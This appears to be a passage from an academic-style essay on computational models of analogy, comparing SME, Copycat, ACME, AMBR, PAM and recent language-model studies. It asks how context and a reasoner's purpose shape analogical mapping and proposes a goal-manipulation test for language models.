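This is a convincing answer to the claim about what is possible in principle, but a less convincing defence of SME on its own. In the brick example, PHINEAS finds the missing path, and SME matches whatever PHINEAS gives it. The example therefore supports the idea that a matcher needs another process that can revise the descriptions, which is close to Chalmers and colleagues' complaint.

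Morrison and Dietrich try to settle the dispute by separating two tasks. They argue that SME models how someone understands an analogy offered by another person, while Copycat is closer to a model of how someone produces a new one. On this view, it is legitimate to give SME hand-written descriptions, because a person who hears "the atom is like the solar system" already knows something about both.

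The division is useful, but the problem remains even when people only have to understand an analogy. The people who looked at the drawings had both creatures in front of them and didn't have to think of a comparison, yet they still described the same hand in two ways. Similarly, a listener who already knows a lot about DNA must select different facts to understand how it is like a zipper and how it is like a computer program.

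### How much of Copycat is built by hand?

Copycat's designers wrote its Slipnet by hand, deciding which concepts could slip to which others and how easily. They also gave each concept a fixed "conceptual depth", which makes some concepts more resistant to slipping. Forbus and colleagues object that nothing constrains these numbers except the wish for appealing answers, and that the designers have therefore tailored the program just as they accuse others of doing. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentions a similar possible criticism of the codelets, since a designer writes those in advance too.

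Copycat's designers, however, wrote a single Slipnet for all letter-string problems, whereas Chalmers and colleagues accuse SME's users of writing new descriptions to suit each analogy. The designers knew that "length" might be useful somewhere, but they didn't tell the program to use it for mrrjjj and ignore it for ijk. Copycat selects the relevant concepts itself, but only from a short list that its designers thought might be relevant.

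That list limits what Copycat can do. Forbus and colleagues ask whether, if abc changes to abd, "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". Copycat could solve this problem only if someone had already linked closeness to the sun with position in the alphabet. SME could match the two orderings without such a link if both descriptions used the relation "greater than", one for distance and the other for alphabetical position.

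The proviso matters because SME matches only identical relations. If one description used "closer to the sun" and the other "earlier in the alphabet", a person or another program would first have to reword them so that the relations matched. SME is more general than Copycat, but solving the planet problem still depends on a good description.

People may learn such descriptions gradually. Forbus and colleagues report that four-year-olds did no better than chance at deciding whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with big-big-little. The children could learn to see the match after much practice within each dimension, or after learning a word for a pattern, such as "symmetry". Forbus and colleagues suggest that experience and language give children a more uniform way of describing different things. This would explain how some descriptions can be ready before a comparison without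 a programmer who knows which comparison is coming.

They also dispute the charge that SME works only on tiny descriptions. PHINEAS's explanation of heat used 88 relations among 11 things, while a typical Copycat problem had 15 relations among 9. But a large description can still be carefully chosen, so the size of a description doesn't resolve the complaint about selection. A more relevant reply is that other programs computed many of the descriptions SME has worked on, sometimes for purposes unrelated to analogy, and in those cases nobody could have chosen the facts to suit the match.

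Burns and Holyoak's attempt to solve letter-string problems with ACME helps show what Copycat adds. Given xyz without any help, ACME answered zyw, which some people also give. To get wyz, the researchers had to assume that the start of one string corresponded to the end of the other. To get xyd, they replaced the alphabetical-order information with simpler definitions of the letters.

Burns and Holyoak are right that a presumed correspondence is not itself an answer, because ACME still has to work out the rest. But a person had to think of the reversal for ACME, whereas in Copycat's run it came from the program's failure to find a letter after z.

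ACME did better in other ways. Without any presumptions, it answered kjh to the kji problem, as people often do. It could also produce kjl, which some people give but Copycat can't reach, because Copycat would have to swap the two ends of the string and then swap them back. Some people change mrrjjj to mrsjjk, replacing every third letter with its successor. Copycat never does this because it has no procedure for linking every third letter. Its descriptions depend on context only in ways its designers anticipated.

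### What happened just before

Copycat also starts every run with the same standard set of codelets, which have fixed urgencies, and it doesn't store the results of earlier problems. A person who has just discovered that xyz can be read backwards might look at the next string differently. Under a test Hofstadter proposed, if the order of earlier problems changes the answers people prefer, it should change a program's answers in the same way.

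According to Forbus and colleagues, Bruce Burns found in 1996 that solving some letter-string analogies shifted which solutions people preferred on later ones. This can happen even when the later strings and the instructions are the same, so the difference comes from the person's recent history. People might carry over a way of describing strings, such as looking for groups, or a more general habit, such as trying a reversal when the simple rule fails. We can't tell which from the shift in preferred answers alone.

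Recent events can have this sort of influence in AMBR (Associative Memory-Based Reasoning), a program designed by the cognitive scientist Boicho Kokinov. AMBR's memory consists of many small units, each holding a piece of knowledge, such as one object or relation from a past event. A unit's activation represents its current relevance, and more active units work faster. Activation comes from what the program currently perceives and from its current goal, and spreads through the links between units. It fades gradually, so some remains from what the program was doing before.

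AMBR spreads its description of a past event over many units, and it recalls only part of the event if some of them stay inactive. It starts to match the active parts with the new problem before it has recalled the rest. Promising matches then pass activation back to the units they involve, which can lead the program to recall more of the same event.

Unlike Copycat, AMBR can take a goal into account. The goal is one of several sources of activation, and it can influence what the program recalls, which facts enter the description and how the program matches them. Because these steps overlap, it is difficult to tell which of them a goal has affected.

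Kokinov also tested whether recent experience affects how people solve problems. In one problem, a person in a forest wants to boil an egg but has only a wooden container, which would burn over a fire. One solution is to heat a stone in the fire and drop it into the water, which is analogous to heating a glass of water with an electric immersion heater. People were more likely to solve the problem if they had recently thought about the heater, but this advantage shrank over time.

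Everyone had the same goal of heating the water, so the goal can't explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that recent events affect problem-solving by analogy, but it doesn't show that they affect every step, as they do in AMBR. Thinking about the heater may only have made it easier to recall, and the mapping would then have been straightforward.

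## Context and goals in learned models of analogy

People wrote the knowledge that Copycat and PHINEAS rely on and most of the descriptions that ACME and SME match. A model can instead learn about words from large amounts of text, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts about Cuba matter. However, it is harder to tell which facts such a model is using. The label IMPORTANT is visible in ACME's input, but a learned model may represent Cuba as hundreds of numbers, with no single number for its rainfall or its revolution.

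### One relation for each pair of words

Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, turns each word into a list of numbers called a *vector*. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The relation between two words is then the difference between their vectors. Suppose, with invented vectors of only two numbers, that "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (4, 1). To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", we calculate

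king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 3),

and look for the word whose vector is nearest to (4, 3), which we hope is "queen".

The computer scientist Peter Turney had already learned relations from text in another way, by counting the word patterns in which a pair of words occurs. His *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) compared one relation with another but did not map whole systems. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008) then mapped sets of words, such as those for the solar system and the atom, without hand-coded relations.

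Both methods give a pair of words the same relation wherever the pair appears. Ngo, Afantenos and colleagues (2026), in *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy*, object that the relation people care about depends on the context. Their example is "flower is to petal as tree is to leaf", which looks fine on its own because petals are parts of flowers and leaves are parts of trees. But if one sentence says that decomposed leaves provide fertilizer for trees, and another says that infected petals endanger flowers, the analogy no longer seems to hold, because the leaves help the trees while the petals harm the flowers.

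Context can also create an analogy. Few people would say that leaves are to trees as lentils are to humans. But the comparison makes sense if each pair appears in a sentence about one thing supplying another, as when lentils provide humans with protein.

A standard test set for word analogies gives no context and puts flower and petal in the same part-whole category as tonne and kilogram, so a program is supposed to treat the two pairs as analogous. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) add in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that many words have several meanings, and that four words alone may not show which meaning applies.

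### Letting the sentence decide

Ngo and colleagues take the context from FrameNet, a database in which linguists have labelled each sentence with the type of situation it describes, called a *frame*, and the role each phrase plays. "Provide" and "furnish" both belong to the frame for supplying. The leaves and the lentils play the same role in this frame, and so do the trees and the humans.

The program receives two verbs (or other words that introduce the frame) and one phrase that goes with each, and classifies whether the two phrases play the same role. "Provide is to the trees as furnish is to humans" is valid, but "provide is to the trees as furnish is to lentils" is not. The researchers generated about six million examples, half of them valid, and used them to train a small neural network. It classified 89 per cent of new examples correctly.

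To label a phrase in a new sentence, the program compares it with seven labelled examples of each role in the frame and picks the role whose examples produce the most valid analogies. Given the correct frames and phrases, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. A similar network that named the role directly, from the same verb and phrase, was right only 21 per cent of the time. When the researchers added their method to an existing program that also has to find the frames and phrases, overall accuracy rose only from 48.95 to 49.81 per cent.

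The network does not receive role names, but people's labels still determine which examples count as valid. It compares phrases only within a single frame, so something else has to identify that both sentences are about supplying, and that step makes the leaves relevant as fertilizer.

Context here means the surrounding sentence, which can conflict with a reader's purpose. A teacher using the two sentences about leaves and petals to explain the parts of plants would still want petals to correspond to leaves. The program can't account for this purpose because it isn't in either sentence.

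### Mapping with learned relations

*Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks* (Lu, Ichien and Holyoak, 2022) combines learned vectors with the kind of soft constraints that ACME uses. Its model, PAM, represents each case as a network of words. Each word has a Word2vec vector, and each link between two words has a vector for their relation.

BART, an earlier program of theirs, supplies the relation vectors. It learns 135 relations, such as part-whole and contrast, each from at most a few dozen word pairs, some that have the relation and some that don't. For a new pair, such as finger and hand, it takes each relation in each direction and estimates the probability that the relation holds and the probability that the first word plays the first role. These estimates make up a vector of 540 numbers, and a person can look up what each one means, unlike the numbers in a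 Word2vec vector.

PAM looks for the mapping that gives the highest value of

Σ *m*ᵢₖ*m*ⱼₗ*S*(*R*ᵢⱼ, *R*ₖₗ) + *α* Σ *m*ᵢₖ*S*(*W*ᵢ, *W*ₖ)

where

- *i* and *j* are words in the source, and *k* and *l* are words in the target;
- *m*ᵢₖ is the probability that *i* corresponds to *k*;
- *R*ᵢⱼ is the vector for the relation between *i* and *j*, and *W*ᵢ is the vector for the word *i*;
- *S* is the similarity of two vectors, adjusted to give more weight to distinctive matches;
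- *α* sets how much the similarity of words counts compared with the similarity of relations.

The first sum is high if similar relations connect corresponding words, and the second is high if the words themselves are alike. PAM starts with every correspondence equally probable. Over 500 rounds, it raises the probability of those with the most support and pushes the rest towards zero. It keeps each word's probabilities adding up to 1 throughout, which favours one-to-one mappings.

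In one test, 1,280 people matched sets of three words such as "weapon, gun, rifle" and "mammal, dog, beagle". The pair "weapon, gun" could correspond to either "mammal, dog" or "dog, beagle", so people had to consider all three words together. They got 74 per cent of such problems completely right, and PAM got 83 per cent. On Turney's 20 science analogies and metaphors, PAM found 85 per cent of the correspondences, compared with 88 per cent for people and 92 per cent for Turney's own program. PAM still scored 77 per cent on these when it used only the similarity of the words, so its learned relations added only 8 percentage points.

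BART's relations mattered more when PAM compared the story of the general with the tumour problem. With them, PAM found all seven correspondences that people generally agree on, such as the army with the rays and the fortress with the tumour. With Word2vec differences instead, it found only two.

But the researchers prepared these descriptions partly by hand. A text-processing program picked out the frequent words and the links between them, and the researchers then added that the commander controls the army and that the doctor uses rays. They also replaced "general" with "commander" so that the program would not mistake the noun for the adjective. PAM needs far less hand-coding than ACME, but it doesn't yet work directly from a story.

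It also stops once it has the correspondences, so something else would have to infer that the doctor should divide the rays.

### Where a purpose enters PAM

Neither sum in the formula represents a purpose. The parameter *α* can reflect a general preference for relations over look-alikes, and Lu and colleagues lower it to model older children, but it applies equally to all relations. The adjustment for distinctive matches picks out particular relations, but it depends only on the two cases, so it would pick out the same ones for a forecaster as for a sugar planter.

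The modellers represent a purpose by giving extra weight to chosen words or relations. They tested this on Spellman and Holyoak's story about economic and military aid, in which Barebrute could correspond to either Hungerall or Millpower. This nearly repeats the human experiment on a learned model, since the words and relations stay the same and only the weights change.

The modellers reduced the stories to lists of nine and ten words, including the countries' names, "rich", "poor", "strong", "weak" and the two kinds of aid. They gave every country the vector for "country", so the names couldn't affect the match. To model a focus on Hungerall, they gave extra weight to every relation that involved it. To model a focus on economic relations, they also emphasised the link between Grainwell and "rich". The military conditions followed the same pattern. On each of 1,000 runs per condition, PAM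 drew the weight at random between 1 and 1.1, where 1 means no emphasis.

PAM favoured Hungerall when economic relations or Hungerall itself had extra weight, and Millpower when military relations or Millpower itself did. Without extra weights, it gave the two countries equal probabilities.

A simplified calculation shows how such a small weight can change the mapping. Suppose that both matches have a support of 1, and that an economic goal raises the support for Hungerall to 1.05. PAM makes each probability proportional to *e*^(*β* × support), where *β* rises from round to round. If *β* is 1, Hungerall's share is .51, but if *β* is 50, it is .92. (The real program also recalculates the support each round, which this leaves out.)

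Economic goals had influenced Spellman and Holyoak's students less than military goals had. PAM also reproduced this difference, even though its weights for the two goals were symmetrical. Lu and colleagues traced the difference to Word2vec, in which "economic" is more similar than "military" to several other words in the stories, such as "rich" and "poor". Military matches are therefore more distinctive and harder to displace. When they removed word similarity from the calculation, the difference disappeared.

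Learned descriptions have an advantage here, because a programmer writing the two kinds of aid as symbols would probably have made them equivalent. But the explanation came after the human results, and nobody has yet tested it with new materials in which the economic words are the distinctive ones.

PAM learns what "economic" means, but it doesn't infer from the instruction to recommend economic policies which relations to emphasise. As with ACME, a person still had to work that out.

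PAM also leaves open whether purpose acts before or during the mapping. The weights affect every round of the matching, as Holyoak and Thagard's theory requires. But the modellers attach them to the networks before the first round, so a defender of Gentner could call them part of the description. The two accounts are difficult to distinguish in a model whose descriptions can include degrees of emphasis.

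### Language models and unfamiliar alphabets

A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike PAM, it can take instructions, so a user can describe two cases and a purpose to it in ordinary words. Researchers have mostly tested whether such models can draw analogies at all.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 did as well as people, or better, on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on letter strings based on rearranged alphabets, while people did about as well as before. In 2025 Webb and colleagues answered that a model did better if it could run code to help it count.

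*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) repeated this sort of test with five newer models. If an invented alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z and the task is to replace the last letter with its successor, mqa becomes mqt. A model that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer mqb. The test had 100 problems for each of six kinds of change, including sorting letters and repairing a faulty sequence. The letters were either neighbours in the invented alphabet or two places apart.

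| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5 per cent on the harder version. Therefore, the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found now affects only some language models.

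The test measures sensitivity to context, because the prompt determines which letter follows "a". But the prompt gives the new order explicitly, and the goal is always to apply the same change to another string. The test resembles Copycat's task more than the choice between a trading partner and a new member.

### How a model applies a relation

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside language models. The researchers gave Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...". They kept only problems for which the model could supply both facts but couldn't produce the answer from "*1984*" alone. For each model, they studied 500 problems it solved and 500 it failed.

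As a model processes text, it computes a vector for each word at each layer. The researchers copied these vectors into other prompts that led the model to describe the vectors' contents. The vectors for "Jane Austen" and "*1984*" carried facts about the author and the book whether or not the model solved the analogy. Information about the relation, "author of", was much more common when the model solved it.

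They then tried to repair the failures by replacing the first pair with one from a problem the model had solved. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of them, depending on the model. For the rest, they copied the vector for the second item ("Jane Austen" in this example) to the position of the word "as". With the best combination of layers, this corrected 26 to 38 per cent of the remaining problems. In these cases a good example of the relation had not been enough, and the model also needed help to apply the relation to the new item. People usually find it easy to apply a relation once they know it.

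These results show more clearly how a relation reaches the answer, but a purpose could have little effect on the answers to these problems. The researchers removed relations that allow more than one answer, so that each problem had a single right one. A person comparing *Persuasion* with *1984* might be interested in the author, the date or the genre, and the test excludes that kind of choice.

### Matching stories

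Stories leave more room for different matches. Lee and colleagues also gave versions of these models a story and two others to compare with it, one analogous and one that only used similar nouns. The model had to choose the analogous story when the two were shown in either order.

To measure how well two stories lined up inside the model, the researchers compared the vectors of all their words and counted mutual best matches, in which each word is the other's closest counterpart. The score is this count divided by the number of words in the shorter story, so a 10-word story and a 12-word story with 4 such pairs score 4/10. When the model chose correctly, the analogous story had the higher score. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the look-alike story had the higher score in most layers. This correlation doesn't show that the word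 pairing causes the choice.

More recent models are much better at recognising analogous stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, asked models to rate 20 candidate stories by how closely they paralleled a given story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about .82, where 1 means that every analogous story ranks above all the others. Two small Llama models scored about .35. Given one analogous story and one other, the two stronger models rated the analogous one higher about 89 per cent of the time, while the small models did no better than chance.

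McGovern and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the small models' internal vectors, to test whether the vectors contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect. For stories, the classifiers did no better than the models' answers. For parallel phrases in Latin sermons, the classifiers scored .93, while the models' answers scored below .18. But a classifier given only how far apart two phrases were scored .98, so the .93 is weak evidence that the models understood the parallels.

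In this test, two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. This gives the researchers an answer key, but a story can illustrate more than one proverb. A tale about someone who misses a train and meets an old friend could show that bad luck has its compensations, or that people should leave home earlier. The best match for this tale depends on the point someone wants to make, and the researchers never told the models of any such point.

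### Descriptions written by a language model

In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present YARN, a system that splits a story into events and uses a language model to describe each one in more general terms. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload" and also "struggle". A separate program derived from SME's approach then looks for the best one-to-one mapping between the events of two stories.

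This partly answers the objection about ready-made descriptions, because nobody writes the descriptions by hand. The descriptions also depend on the rest of the story. On its own, "Tomorrow is their second anniversary" might be described as "anniversary" or "planning", but after a series of hardships it is better described as a success.

However, YARN describes each story before comparing it with another, so the second story can't change how it describes the first. People, by contrast, saw three or four prongs on the same creature depending on what they compared it with. YARN's instructions also don't include a reader's purpose, although adding one would be simple. For a manager who wanted to prevent burnout, the important thing about Johnny might be his stress rather than the raise he gets at the end.

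The descriptions help the matching. When Qwen3-8B supplied only the events, YARN chose the analogous story from four options 17 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. With more general descriptions, this rose to 46 per cent, while the language model's best result on its own was 41 per cent.

A second test had two options, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The right answer shared the original story's subject matter in "near" analogies but not in "far" ones.

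| Method | Near analogies | Far analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 79% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B with YARN, concepts and evaluations | 63% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly | 76% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 75% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with YARN, concepts only | 64% | 46% |

Subject matter had a large effect on most of these results, though it should be irrelevant. The form of the instructions mattered too. With the same stories and task, telling Qwen3-8B to reason first raised its accuracy by 27 points on near analogies and lowered it by 10 points on far ones. It made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models, so the figures don't show how much such details affect the strongest ones.

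A changed answer would be weak evidence that a model had understood a goal. If a model's choice can depend on whether it reasons first, that choice might also change because a sentence about trade makes the word "trade" more prominent.

### A goal test for language models

None of these experiments gives a language model the same two cases with different goals. Even researchers who compare models with psychological theory tend to leave purpose out. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) scores programs, including several GPT models, on whether they implement the mechanisms that theories of analogy and metaphor propose. Its four criteria for analogy come from Gentner's theory: one-to-one mapping, structural consistency, systematicity and the ability to draw inferences. A program could meet all four without taking account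 of what the analogy is for. Petersen and colleagues, by contrast, tell language researchers that every step of an analogy depends on its purpose, but they don't test this.

A test could follow the design of Spellman and Holyoak's experiments but use new stories, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the originals. Some runs would omit the goal, to show which match the model produces without one, and others would replace the goal with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

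The goal should also avoid words from the stories. If the stories say that a country "gives economic aid", the researchers could tell the model to advise a bank on where to lend. A model that switched partners would then have had to infer that economic aid was relevant. The researchers should also vary the order of the options and the phrasing of each goal, and check that unambiguous elements keep their partners.

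Language models would also allow an experimental control that is impossible with people. In models such as Llama, the vectors for a word depend only on that word and the text before it, so a goal stated after both cases can't change the vectors already computed for them. A student who learns the goal late, by contrast, can reread the stories and reinterpret them. If the model's correspondences between the cases still changed with the goal, the goal must have affected how the model used those vectors.

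Even this wouldn't completely rule out a new description, because a model that reasons in writing can restate the cases before matching them. Researchers could compare answers with and without written reasoning. They could also use Lee and colleagues' measure of mutual best matches to see whether putting the goal first changes how the two cases line up.

### Searching by purpose and mechanism

Some search systems make purpose an explicit part of their input. In *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017), Tom Hope, Joel Chan, Aniket Kittur and Dafna Shahaf described a way to search a large collection of product ideas for useful analogies. They paid people online to mark which words in a product's description concerned its purpose (what it was for) and which concerned its mechanism (how it worked). A neural network learned from these examples to give every product two vectors,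 one for its purpose and one for its mechanism.

A designer can then ask for products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. Someone who wants to keep food cold without electricity, for example, might find a clay pot that cools by evaporation. An ordinary text search would tend to return more refrigerators, because their descriptions share the most words.

Hope and colleagues tested the system by asking people to come up with new product ideas after seeing some of these results. These participants were more likely to produce creative ideas than those who saw results from traditional search methods. This is good evidence that separating purpose from mechanism helps people find useful sources, but it doesn't show that the purpose changed how they mapped a source to their own problem, because the groups saw different sources.

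As in MAC/FAC, the purpose is part of the description. But the system relies on the purpose stated by the product's inventor, so a clay pot described only as a way to store water would be hard to find in a search for cooling.

Later systems describe ideas in more detail. In 2022 Hope and colleagues published a version that divides a product into many smaller purposes and mechanisms, so a search can use just one of them. They reported that this version improved the quality of search results and inspirations by 50 to 60 per cent over strong alternatives. Lu and colleagues suggest that PAM could help search patents for analogies but have not built such a system.

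Also in 2022, Hyeonsu Kang and colleagues tested a search engine for scientific papers on problems from scientists' own research. The most productive papers tended to address a problem that resembled the scientist's in general terms but differed in its details, so the scientist had to adapt the idea. A closer match of purpose was therefore not always better.
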